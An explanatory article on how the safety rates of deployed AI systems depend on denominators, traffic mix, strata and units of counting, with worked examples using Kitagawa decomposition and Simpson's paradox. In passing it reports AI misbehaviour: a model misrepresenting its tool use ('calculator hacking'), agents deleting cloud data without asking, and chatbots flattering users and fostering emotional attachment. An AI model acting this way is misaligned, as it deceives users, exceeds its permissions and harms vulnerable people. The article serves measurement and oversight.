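# Denominators, traffic mix and units of counting in the safety rates of deployed AI systems

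## What a deployed safety rate measures

Companies that offer AI systems to the public describe the safety of those systems mostly in rates. The numerator of a deployed safety rate is a count of events, such as harmful responses, and the denominator is the amount of use that was checked for those events. "Deployed" means that the rate is measured on production traffic, which is the real requests that users send to the system, rather than on prompts that a tester wrote.

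In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with the models, Anthropic reported one group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one stretch of output from the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not break the company's harassment policy, which means that 0.0466%, or about one in 2,150, would. At that rate, there would be 4,660 violations in ten million outputs and 466,000 in a billion. The absolute count, which is the number of events in a period, can't be calculated from a percentage without knowing the total.

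### How a company gets the number

Widely used AI systems handle too many messages for people to read them all. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was handling more than 2.5 billion a day at the time of the usage study discussed in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. A company therefore draws a sample, labels each item automatically, counts the labels and divides by the size of the sample. The labels come from either a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, or a second language model that judges each item according to written instructions.

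*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The team randomly sampled user turns from stored conversations that software had stripped of identifying details (a turn is one party's contribution before the other responds). A grader model then judged whether the assistant's reply showed a particular misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 categories, some of them forbidden content and others misconduct such as deceiving the user about tool use, and reported the results per 100,000 turns. "Calculator hacking", in which the model does sums with its browser tool while acting as if it had run a search, occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4's live traffic.

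The 1.3 million conversations in that work came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded staff, temporary chats, the Enterprise version for companies, the coding agent Codex, and the API, which other firms use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. For technical reasons, it also excluded every conversation with an attached file. The remaining conversations are a subset of consumer chat. A safety rate calculated from them may be sound and still be of little use for judging a bank's customer-service bot that runs on the same model.

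Labelling errors distort a measured rate more when the event is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are truly unsafe, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags one in every thousand of the safe ones. It produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Dividing flags by conversations gives a rate of 0.109%, roughly eleven times the true rate of 0.01%. If engineers then halve the false alarms, the measured rate drops to 0.059%, even though the conversations are no safer. People can correct for this by rechecking a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations by hand, but the correction is itself an estimate.

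Rare failures are also hard to detect by sampling. Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A random sample of one million conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of including it. Even if a sample of that size contains no failures, the true rate could be as high as three per million, at the usual 95% confidence.

A safety rate also depends on where in the system the company measures it. OpenAI's harassment estimate for GPT-5.4 covers what the model produces by itself, without the additional safeguards used in deployment, so OpenAI expects the rate in actual use to be lower. The estimate is a forecast of a deployed rate, because OpenAI made it before release by having GPT-5.4 write new replies in real conversations between users and an earlier model.

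### Messages, conversations, users and tasks

The unit of analysis is what the labeller classifies as harmful or not. The smallest unit in common use is the message, a single piece of text from the user or the system. The system's messages are also called responses, outputs or completions, and the denominator for a rate of harmful responses is the number of these messages. A conversation is a single thread of messages and may contain two or several hundred.

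In practice, a user is an account. Many accounts are idle, so companies count active users, meaning accounts that used the service at least once in a stated period. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2025 usage study, reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly active users. More accounts count as active over a month than over a week, and each has had longer to receive a bad response, so weekly and monthly figures for the same harm are not comparable.

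The denominator of a safety rate can be the number of messages, conversations or users. If one person gets four harmful replies in a single long conversation, that is four events when counting messages but one when counting conversations or users, and the rates can differ widely.

An agent is a model that carries out a job in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A single job can involve hundreds of tool calls, so safety rates for agents need their own unit of counting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the task as the denominator. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra continue them in a simulated workspace, and used a monitor to grade any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 is conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage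 without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above, or in 0.063% of tasks. It flagged Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times, or in 0.135% of tasks.

OpenAI regenerated and graded only the final turn of each task and left the earlier turns unchanged. The "per task" rate therefore excludes anything Astra might have done earlier in a long task.

Some published rates come from deliberately difficult test cases rather than ordinary use. OpenAI also runs its models on sets of hard cases, built around requests that earlier models handled badly, and the Astra card warns that error rates on these are not representative of average production traffic. In one set of simulated office jobs with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, Astra produced an unwanted outcome 3.0% of the time under the default confirmation rules. That is nearly fifty times the 0.063%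 from the staff's coding tasks. The two figures use different definitions of misconduct, so the choice of cases does not explain the whole gap. But the denominator of the 3.0% is a set of tasks that testers designed to be difficult, so the figure is not a forecast for ordinary office work.

### Three factors behind every count

Most of what people ask an AI system gives a particular harm no opening. Someone who wants a spreadsheet reformatted is not going to get dangerous advice about suicide. An at-risk conversation is one in which the harm in question could occur, for instance because the user has mentioned suicide. The at-risk share is the fraction of all responses that belong to such conversations, and the failure rate is the fraction of those at-risk responses that fall short of the desired behaviour. Then:

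harmful responses = total responses × at-risk share × failure rate

Divide both sides by total responses and the overall rate turns out to be a product of two quite different things:

overall rate = at-risk share × failure rate

If a service gives 100 million responses in a month and 0.1% of them are at-risk, it gives 100,000 at-risk responses. At a failure rate of 10%, 10,000 of those are harmful, or 1 in 10,000 of all responses. Suppose the service then grows by another 100 million responses a month, all of them recipes and spreadsheet formulas. The numbers of at-risk and harmful responses stay the same, but the at-risk share falls to 0.05% and the overall rate of harmful responses falls to 1 in 20,000, so the company could truthfully announce that harmful responses had become half as common.

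| Change from the starting month | Total responses | At-risk share | Failure rate | Harmful responses | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 0.1% | 10% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmless use doubles the total | 200 million | 0.05% | 10% | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| The model fails half as often | 100 million | 0.1% | 5% | 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| All use doubles in step | 200 million | 0.1% | 10% | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

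A reader who sees only the overall rate cannot tell whether the model was repaired or users asked for more recipes that month, because both give 1 in 20,000. If all traffic grows in step, the problem is in some ways worse, because the rate stays the same while the number of harmful responses doubles. If the new traffic has different failure rates, the result can even be Simpson's paradox, where a trend that holds in every part of the traffic reverses in the overall rate.

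The equation is true by definition, but only if the at-risk conversations contain all the failures. It omits some if the classifier that finds at-risk conversations misses any that fail, or if harm sometimes occurs in conversations with no sign of risk. Suppose one in a million of the other 99.9 million responses also does harm. That adds about 100 failures to the 10,000, an increase of only 1%. At one in 10,000, it would add nearly 10,000, and the failure rate would cover only about half of all failures.

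The company also has some freedom in deciding which conversations count as at-risk. Suppose it widens the definition to include milder signs of distress, the at-risk share rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the model handles all the added conversations well. The failure rate falls from 10% to 5%, even though no response has changed. Readers need the overall rate and the absolute count, which stay the same, to tell this from a real improvement. OpenAI warns in its mental health figures that its estimates of how common such conversations are may change materially as it refines its taxonomies, the written guides that define what belongs in each category.

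### Users' circumstances and the system's failures

The at-risk share measures how common it is for people to bring a certain kind of problem to the system, and the failure rate measures how often the system responds inadequately when they do. News reports and company posts often present the two together, and they are easy to confuse. For example, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is an at-risk share. It also estimated that an update cut inadequate responses in this area by 65%, which is a change in the failure rate.

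The prevalence can double because more people in distress have started using the product, or because a better classifier has found those who were already there, even if the replies are no worse. The replies could also get much worse without changing the prevalence.

A deployed system can affect prevalence, so a company can't dismiss it as a fact about the outside world, though that is a fair first approximation for most harms. OpenAI also tracks emotional reliance, where a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships or obligations. A chatbot that flatters people and keeps them talking could help to produce that attachment, and would then be partly responsible for a rise in the at-risk share. With suicidal thoughts too, a bad reply early in a conversation could make the rest of it more dangerous.

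*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, by outside researchers Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), borrows from epidemiology the idea of exposure, which it defines as the opportunity for harm to occur. Its worked example concerns conversations in which users in the United States seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these, per calendar year, the system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The question covers only these at-risk conversations, so requests for recipes don't dilute the answer. In the equation, exposure is total responses times at-risk share, and the failure rate is harm per unit of exposure.

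### Rates as part of a safety argument

Deployed safety rates matter most when a company has made a promise based on them, as in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been sketching them for advanced AI. But the context changes after release as new users arrive and the company updates the model, so an assumption that was true at release may be false a few months later.

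A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity, with a threshold, that shows whether such an assumption still holds. The idea comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, stress that a claim has failed if its indicator crosses the threshold, but that it can also fail without the indicator crossing it. Suppose a company claims that its model handles at-risk conversations properly, and uses as its indicator whether harmful responses stay below 1 in 10,000 of all traffic. If harmless use doubles, as in the table, and the failure rate in at-risk conversations rises from 10% to 19%, the number of harmful responses rises from 10,000 to 19,000. The overall rate is then 0.95 in 10,000, which is below the threshold.

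## How a change in traffic mix moves the overall rate

The recipes and spreadsheet formulas in the earlier example did no harm, but the traffic that a growing service adds usually does some, at a different rate from its existing traffic. The company often changes the model in the same months. To separate the effects of the two changes, a reader needs a harm rate for each part of the traffic. Each part, such as consumer chat or coding, is called a stratum, and the traffic mix is the set of the strata's shares of total traffic.

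### The overall rate as a weighted average

Let wₖ be the share of traffic in stratum k and rₖ the harm rate there. The overall rate R is the average of the stratum rates, weighted by the shares:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … = Σ wₖrₖ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) also writes a patient group's recovery rate as a weighted average of the rates for men and women. R can change because the rates change, the shares change, or both.

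A hypothetical company has two products, consumer chat and coding, and counts each chat and each coding session as one conversation. Between the first quarter and the second, the harm rate rises by 20% in both products, and coding use grows fifteenfold.

| Quarter and stratum | Conversations | Share | Harms per 100,000 | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1, consumer chat | 80 million | 80% | 20 | 16,000 |
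| Quarter 1, coding | 20 million | 20% | 1 | 200 |
| **Quarter 1, overall** | 100 million | 100% | 16.2 | 16,200 |
| Quarter 2, consumer chat | 100 million | 25% | 24 | 24,000 |
| Quarter 2, coding | 300 million | 75% | 1.2 | 3,600 |
| **Quarter 2, overall** | 400 million | 100% | 6.9 | 27,600 |

The overall rate fell by 57%, so the company could announce that harm per conversation had more than halved, even though both products got worse and the number of harms rose by 70%.

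Dilution is a fall in the overall rate caused by growth in traffic with a below-average harm rate. One extra conversation in stratum k changes the overall rate R by about (rₖ − R)/N, where rₖ is the stratum's harm rate and N is the total number of conversations. In quarter 1, coding has a rate of 1 per 100,000 and the average is 16.2, so each added coding conversation lowers the average. At the quarter 1 harm rates, the quarter 2 traffic would have produced 23,000 harms in 400 million conversations, or 5.75 per 100,000. Growth in coding could therefore have cut the overall rate by almost two thirds with no change to the model.

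A change in traffic mix can also make a company's overall rate worse. If coding had stayed at 20 million sessions and consumer chat had grown to 180 million, the overall rate would have risen from 16.2 to 18.1 with no change to the model. A company that opens its chatbot to a more vulnerable group of users may report a worse rate even in a quarter when it improves every reply.

### Splitting the change into mix and rate

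Demographers had this problem long before AI companies did. A country with many old people tends to have a high death rate even if its hospitals are good, so a fair comparison of two countries has to separate age from health. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a professor of sociology and demography at the University of Chicago, published a way to split the difference between two such rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give her formula in modern notation. With a prime marking quarter 2, it is:

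mix effect = Σ ½(rₖ + r′ₖ) × (w′ₖ − wₖ)

rate effect = Σ ½(wₖ + w′ₖ) × (r′ₖ − rₖ)

The first line multiplies each stratum's change in share by its average harm rate over the two quarters. Consumer chat's share falls by 55 percentage points and its average rate is 22, so it contributes −12.1. Coding's share rises by 55 points and its average rate is 1.1, so it contributes +0.6. The mix effect is the sum of the two, −11.5.

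The second line multiplies each change in rate by the stratum's average share. Consumer chat's rate rises by 4 at an average share of 52.5%, and coding's rises by 0.2 at 47.5%, which gives 2.1 + 0.1 = +2.2. Together, −11.5 and +2.2 make up the whole change of −9.3.

Kitagawa's formula uses averages because the size of each effect otherwise depends on which change comes first. If the shares change first, R falls by 10.45, from 16.2 to 5.75, and the higher harm rates then add 1.15. If the harm rates rise first, they add 3.24, and the new shares then subtract 12.54. For each effect, the formula gives the midpoint of the two results.

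She also published a three-component version, which separates out the interaction between mix and rates. In the example, it gives −10.45 for mix, +3.24 for rates and −2.09 for the interaction. Both versions are correct, but a company that quotes "the rate effect" has to state which one it used, because for the same two quarters one gives 3.2 and the other 2.2.

A simpler method, direct standardisation, removes the effect of traffic mix by applying both quarters' rates to one fixed set of shares. On quarter 1 shares, the standardised rate for quarter 2 is 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 19.4, up 20% from 16.2, which is the same percentage increase as in each product's own rate.

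The choice of fixed shares made no difference there, because both harm rates rose by the same proportion. It would matter if consumer chat improved slightly, from 20 to 19, while coding worsened from 1 to 5. The standardised rate would then stay at 16.2 on quarter 1 shares but rise by 48%, from 5.75 to 8.5, on quarter 2 shares. A standardised rate is an average, so a small improvement in a large stratum can cancel a fivefold increase in a small one.

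Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method needs only the proportions and rates, which helps when privacy prevents the release of individual records. For the invented company, an outsider could do every calculation above from four shares and four harm rates, without access to conversations.

The U.S. Census Bureau's user's manual, *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, covers the method for any number of factors and populations. In *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, Vaupel and Canudas-Romo prove a version for averages that change continuously over time.

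The manual also warns against confusing decomposition with regression, which estimates how strongly a characteristic predicts an outcome. A person's race may predict poverty well in a regression, even though changes in the population's racial make-up explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Likewise, if each type of use kept the same share of traffic, the type of use would explain none of a change in the overall rate, even if it predicted very well which conversations go wrong.

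### When the trend reverses

The two-quarter example, in which the harm rate rises in every stratum but falls overall, is a case of Simpson's paradox. Few people expect this to be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey in which Bandyopadhyay and colleagues asked university students whether an inequality that holds in each of two groups must also hold when the groups are combined. Only 12% correctly answered that it need not.

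A reversal can happen only if harm rates differ between strata and the strata's shares of traffic differ between periods. The ranges of the stratum rates in the two periods must also overlap, because a weighted average lies between its lowest and highest components. Suppose coding had begun at 19 harms per 100,000 instead of 1, and both products' rates had risen by 20%, coding's to 22.8 and the other product's from 20 to 24. The overall rate would then have risen whatever the mix, because the quarter 1 average could not have been above 20 and the quarter 2 average could not have been below 22.8.

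If both products' harm rates rise by 20% from their original values of 20 and 1, the overall rate still falls as long as coding's share grows from 20% to a little over 34%. At the 75% share that coding actually reaches, both harm rates could have risen to 2.8 times their original level before the overall rate exceeded its original 16.2.

With fixed shares, a reversal is impossible. If wₖ is the same in both periods, the change in R is

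R′ − R = Σ wₖ(r′ₖ − rₖ)

If the traffic mix is fixed and the harm rate rises in every stratum, R must rise too, because the change in R is the sum of the strata's changes weighted by their shares, and no share is negative. The relative change in R must also lie between the smallest and largest relative changes in the strata. In the example, every stratum's rate rose by 20%, so standardisation gave exactly 20%.

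Full reversals are probably rare. In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the estimated chance of one in a randomly generated table was at most 3%. AI traffic isn't a random table, and a reversal is more likely than that when harm rates differ widely and one product grows rapidly. A mix effect needs only some difference in rates between strata and some shift in their shares, while a full reversal also needs every stratum to move against the total.

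The more common case is a real improvement that the change in mix makes look much larger. Suppose that consumer chat's rate falls by 10%, from 20 to 18, that coding's stays at 1, and that traffic grows as before. The overall rate falls by 68%, from 16.2 to 5.25, while the standardised rate falls by only 10%. By Kitagawa's formula, about nine tenths of the fall in the overall rate comes from the mix. This exaggeration is easier to miss than a reversal because consumer chat and the total both improved, so a reader who checks the figures by product finds no contradiction.

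A change in mix can also make an improvement look like a failure. In *Explaining the "Why"*, a paper from the technology company Ant Group, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe an online service with two data centres. From one minute to the next, the first goes from 40 successful requests out of 50 to 45 out of 50, and the second from 10 out of 20 to 55 out of 100. Both success rates rise, to 90% and 55%, but the overall rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7% because the weaker centre now handles most of the requests. Zhou and colleagues divide such changes among their causes with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. For two factors, mix and rates, this gives Kitagawa's midpoint.

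According to *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013), Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903 described early forms of the effect, in which an association differs between a whole population and its parts but does not change direction. Cohen and Nagel first noted a full reversal in 1934. Edward Simpson published his paper on tables that show the effect in 1951, and Colin Blyth called the reversal a paradox in 1972.

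The best-known data come from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined 12,763 applications for autumn 1973 in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). The university had admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, which was 277 fewer women than expected if sex made no difference. But of the 85 departments they checked individually, only four had a statistically significant shortfall of women, and six had a significant shortfall of men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. When Bickel and colleagues calculated the expected number of women for each department and added these up, the university had admitted 60 more women than expected.

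They also invented a university where the mix effect alone makes the admission rates of men and women differ. One department admits half of its applicants of each sex, and the other admits a third. Most men apply to the first and most women to the second, so the university admits 45% of men and 38% of women, although each department admits both sexes at the same rate.

Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, applied direct standardisation to admissions at Berkeley's six largest departments. The unadjusted admission rates were about 45% for men and 30% for women. Weighting each department's rates for men and women by its total number of applicants changed the overall rates to 39% for men and 43% for women.

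In the admissions counts that *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) reprints, women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments and the lower rate in the other two, so this standard example of Simpson's paradox shows a large mix effect without a complete reversal. The women's lead after adjustment depends heavily on one department, which admitted 82% of its 108 female applicants and 62% of its 825 male applicants. If it had admitted women at the men's rate, the standardised rates for women and men would both have been 39%. Standardisation can give a stratum a large weight even when one of its two rates rests on few cases. The same could easily happen with a small AI product, because harms in AI traffic are so rare.

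### Whether the average conversation became safer

The invented company could fairly reply that its figure is correct. A conversation drawn at random from quarter 1 has a 16.2 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, and one drawn from quarter 2 has a 6.9 in 100,000 chance. The fall is real, even though it can be split into components. For some purposes, the overall rate is also the right one. An insurer charging the company a premium per conversation would want the quarter 2 rate, and so would a manager estimating how many harmful conversations a random sample of a given size will contain.

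The fall in the overall rate doesn't mean that any user is safer or that the company did less harm in total. For someone who used the chatbot in the same way in both quarters, the rate rose from 20 in 100,000 to 24, and for a programmer it rose from 1 to 1.2.

Death rates involve the same two questions. Charpentier recounts a comparison by the demographer Joel Cohen in which Sweden's death rate was 9.29 per thousand and Costa Rica's was 8.12, although Sweden's was lower at every age. Costa Rica's overall rate was lower because its population was younger, with half under 20. A random resident of Costa Rica was less likely to die that year than a random resident of Sweden, and an official forecasting the number of funerals would need the unadjusted rate. But that rate would mislead a Swede deciding whether to move to Costa Rica to live longer, because moving wouldn't change their age.

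The company's reply is stronger when the same people move from a riskier kind of use to a safer one. For example, if users who once asked the general chatbot medical questions now ask a separate health product with better safeguards, their risk has fallen even if neither product has changed. The overall rate would reflect that drop, but the standardised rate would stay the same.

The two-quarter example has no obvious sign of such a move, since consumer chat grew by 20 million conversations. But new users may have replaced any who left, which the totals wouldn't show. To check, the company would have to follow the same accounts across both quarters.

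### When stratifying gives the wrong answer

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, argues that the figures by stratum aren't always the ones to trust. He argues that no statistical test on the data can show whether to use them or the overall figure, because the choice depends on knowing what caused what.

His two main examples concern a drug, and the numbers in their tables could be identical. In the first, gender affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Comparing all treated patients with all untreated ones then partly compares men with women, so the separate figures for men and women are right. In the second, the drug works at least partly by changing patients' blood pressure. Grouping patients by their blood pressure after treatment would remove part of the drug's effect, so the pooled figures are right.

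Pearl's rule for this choice is the back-door criterion. In the simplest case, an analyst can split the data by a factor if the treatment doesn't affect that factor and if splitting by it blocks every route by which some other cause influences both treatment and outcome. Pearl also proves a causal form of the fixed-shares result: if an action makes an event more likely in every subpopulation and doesn't change the subpopulations' relative sizes, it must make the event more likely in the whole population. Philosophers still dispute whether confusion about causes explains why people find reversals surprising, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the answer.

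Suppose coding traffic grows after a model update. If an unrelated sales campaign caused the growth, the analyst should compare rates separately for each product, so that the change in mix doesn't distort the estimate of the update's effect. If the traffic grew because the update made the model much better at code, the new mix is partly a result of the update. To measure how the release changed harm per conversation, the company should then count the influx of programmers, as the pooled comparison does.

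Most safety claims are only about whether the new model handles a given conversation better than the old one. Testing such a claim requires holding each conversation type's share of traffic fixed, even when the update caused the shares to change. Experiments that replay old conversations with a new model do this by design.

Comparisons within strata are harder to interpret when cases move between strata. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average score of American school-leavers on the verbal part of the SAT, a college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, but the average fell within every grade band. Among students with a B, for instance, it fell from 486 to 479. Teachers had become more generous with grades, so students who would once have been among the best in the B band now got an A-minus. This lowered the average of the band they left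 and, because they were weaker than the students already there, of the band they joined. The pooled figure is the one to believe here because the students in each band had changed.

A company that widens its definition of an at-risk conversation, as in the earlier example, also moves cases from one group to another, and standardisation doesn't correct for this. Suppose that 10,000 of a million conversations count as at-risk, with 1,000 failures, and that the other 990,000 contain 99. The wider definition adds 10,000 borderline conversations, 50 of them failures, to the at-risk group. The failure rate then falls from 10% to 5.25% in the at-risk group and from 0.01% to 0.005% in the rest. The standardised rate, calculated with each group's original share of conversations, falls by 48%, even though the total number of failures is still 1,099.

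### How the choice of strata changes the answer

Even with stable categories, an analyst has to choose which ones to use, and a finer split can reverse the conclusion drawn from a coarser one. In the two-quarter example, consumer chat's harm rate rose from 20 to 24. Suppose that in quarter 1, teenagers made up 20% of consumer chats, with a rate of 60, and adults made up the rest, with a rate of 10. In quarter 2, both rates are 10% lower, at 54 and 9, but teenagers make up a third of consumer chats. These figures give the same consumer chat rates as the original table, but the rise from 20 to 24 is now entirely due to the larger share of teenagers, since the rate fell in both age groups.

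| Method | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 16.2 | 6.9 | −57% |
| Standardised by product | 16.2 | 19.4 | +20% |
| Standardised by product, with consumer chat split by age | 16.2 | 14.6 | −10% |

Adjusting for a third factor could reverse the result again. Dai and Wang (2025), in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, prove that for any number of factors, one can construct data in which the conclusion reverses each time the analyst adds another. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get better grades than those who don't, but worse grades when the analyst adjusts for age, and better grades again when the analyst also adjusts for parents' income.

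Some breakdowns are still better than others. Pearl's criterion favours splitting by age, because an update to the model is unlikely to change a user's age, and age plausibly affects the risk of harm. Dai and Wang's result proves that such data can exist but doesn't establish how common they are. Still, it means that "we adjusted for traffic mix" is incomplete until the company names the strata.

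Agreement between several breakdowns does not always add evidence. If every business customer uses the API and every private customer uses the app, splitting by customer type or by product produces the same two groups. In *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025) searched real datasets for reversals and found that 20% to 48% of them were redundant in this or a related way.

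Finer strata also contain fewer harms, and an analyst who checks many of them will find some alarming changes by chance. At Berkeley, the department with the strongest apparent bias against women had a result that would occur by chance only 69 times in 100,000. But Bickel and colleagues had checked 85 departments, and the probability that at least one would show a gap that extreme by chance was about 6%.

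## How the unit of counting changes the rate

The invented company with two products counted conversations. If it had counted messages or users instead, the same events would have given different rates, and perhaps a different trend.

### From messages to users

Suppose that 1,000 users each receive ten messages from a chatbot in a week, and that 50 of the 10,000 messages, or 0.5%, are harmful. The share of users who receive a harmful message is 5% if 50 users receive one each, but 0.5% if five users receive ten each.

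| Unit of analysis | 50 users with one harmful message each | 5 users with ten harmful messages each |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 50 of 10,000 (0.5%) | 50 of 10,000 (0.5%) |
| Conversations | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) |
| Users | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) |

One formula covers both cases:

share of users affected = harm rate per message × messages per user ÷ harmful messages per affected user

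The share of accounts with at least one harmful message equals the share of messages that are harmful, times the average number of messages per account, divided by the average number of harmful messages per affected account. If 0.5% of messages are harmful and accounts average 10 messages, then 5% of accounts are affected when each affected account has one harmful message (0.5% × 10 ÷ 1), and 0.5% are affected when each has 10 (0.5% × 10 ÷ 10). A company can calculate the first two quantities from its totals, but it has to link harmful messages to accounts to find the third. The same formula works for conversations.

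Because of that third quantity, the rate per message can improve while just as many people are affected. Suppose an update stops the chatbot from repeating a harmful answer but doesn't prevent the first one. The five people in the second case now receive one harmful message each instead of ten. The rate per message falls by 90%, to 0.05%, but the share of users affected stays at 0.5%.

The share of users who receive at least one harmful message can rise when people use a model more, even if the model hasn't changed. If each message has an independent 0.5% chance of being harmful, someone who receives ten messages has a 4.9% chance of getting at least one harmful one, and someone who receives 40 has an 18% chance.

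Counting users can be less cautious than counting replies, depending on the harm. One set of dangerous instructions may be enough to hurt someone, so for that harm the number of people reached matters most. Flattery probably does more damage with repetition. Ten flattering replies to each of five vulnerable people could be worse than one to each of 50, yet the share of users affected would be a tenth as large. For harms like this, a company would need to publish something like the share of users who received three or more such replies.

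Failures tend to cluster within conversations. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran automatic detectors over 6,237 chatbot replies in 705 conversations from earlier research on chats that showed signs of delusion. If the chatbot had just claimed to have emotions, its next reply was about 3.6 times as likely as an average reply to contain the same claim. For attachment reinforcement, where the chatbot presents the user's company as meeting its own needs, the ratio was 7.3. Some of this clustering may arise because certain conversations are more prone to a behaviour from the start. Whatever the cause, a given number of such replies affects fewer conversations than if they were spread at random.

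### Pooled rates and averages of users' own rates

Heavy users can also make the rate per message differ from the average rate per user. Suppose that 900 light users receive five messages each, of which 1% are harmful, and 100 heavy users receive 200 each, none of them harmful. Then 45 of the 24,500 messages are harmful, a rate of 0.18%. But if the company calculates a rate for each user and averages those rates, the result is 0.9%, about five times as high.

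Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, a paper from the online marketplace eBay, give the general formulas. With hᵢ for the harmful messages that user i received, nᵢ for all of that user's messages and N for the number of users, they are:

pooled rate = Σ hᵢ ÷ Σ nᵢ

average user rate = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

The pooled rate weights each user by their number of messages, so the 100 heavy users supply 82% of the denominator. The average user rate weights all users equally, but it can still differ from the share of users affected. The 45 harmful messages could have reached 45 people (4.5% of users) or nine people who received only harmful messages (0.9%). The average user rate is 0.9% in both cases.

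If the heavy users double their use, the pooled rate falls to 0.10% but the average user rate stays the same. The average is therefore a useful check on dilution by existing heavy users. New users can still dilute it, since adding another thousand people who receive no harmful messages would halve it to 0.45%. The average is also erratic when many people use the service only briefly, because someone who receives only one message has a rate of 100% if that message is harmful.

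The average user rate and the pooled rate can move in opposite directions, and Nie and colleagues report that this happened in eBay's experiments. They illustrate it with two versions of a website and one user from each of two segments. Under the old version, the first user had 200 events in 300 observations and the second had 10 in 30. Under the new version, the figures were 20 in 24 and 100 in 200. The average user rate rose from 50% to 67% while the pooled rate fell from 64% to 54%, an example of Simpson's paradox with users as the strata.

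Nie and colleagues consider both measures useful in a final report, but for detecting small changes they prefer whichever has the smaller statistical error. That preference assumes that all users in a segment share the same underlying rate. The light and heavy users in the example don't, so the pooled rate and the average user rate would differ no matter how much data the company collected. A company then has to choose based on whether it wants to know how often the model produces a harmful message or how often a typical user's messages are harmful.

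### Weekly and yearly shares

A rate per user also needs a period. Suppose that a harm affects 0.2% of users each week, and that the same people use the service every week of the year. If the harm always affects the same people, it affects 0.2% of users in a year. If it falls on a random 0.2% each week, the yearly share is 1 − 0.998⁵², or 9.9%. If it never affects anyone twice, the share is 10.4%. The conversion has the same form as the one for messages:

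yearly share = weekly share × 52 ÷ affected weeks per affected user

A weekly share of 0.2% of users could describe a small group with a lasting problem or a brief problem that reaches one user in ten over a year, and the two would call for quite different responses. If each affected person has four such weeks in a year, for example, the yearly share is 2.6%. The same uncertainty applies to any weekly figure, including the shares of weekly users that OpenAI publishes alongside shares of messages for mental health.

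Turnover among users changes the range of yearly rates that a weekly rate could imply. Suppose a service has 10 million users in any given week but 20 million over the year. A weekly share of 0.2% is 20,000 people. If they are the same people all year, they make up 0.1% of the year's users, and if they are new people every week, they make up 5.2%. To find the actual yearly share, the company has to count distinct affected accounts over the whole year, because that count can't be calculated from weekly percentages.

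### From an agent's steps to its tasks

For agents, the corresponding conversion is from steps to tasks. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a safety failure, the chance of at least one failure in a 300-step task is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. For a 600-step task, it is about 45%.

Dependence between steps can change this figure greatly. If an outsider knows only that 0.1% of all steps fail, the share of 300-step tasks with a failure could be anywhere from 0.1%, if every step fails in the bad tasks and none fails in the others, to 30%, if no task contains more than one failure. Suppose that one task in ten carries a 1% risk per step and the rest carry none. The average is still 0.1% per step, but only 9.5% of tasks contain a failure, because the risky tasks often contain several.

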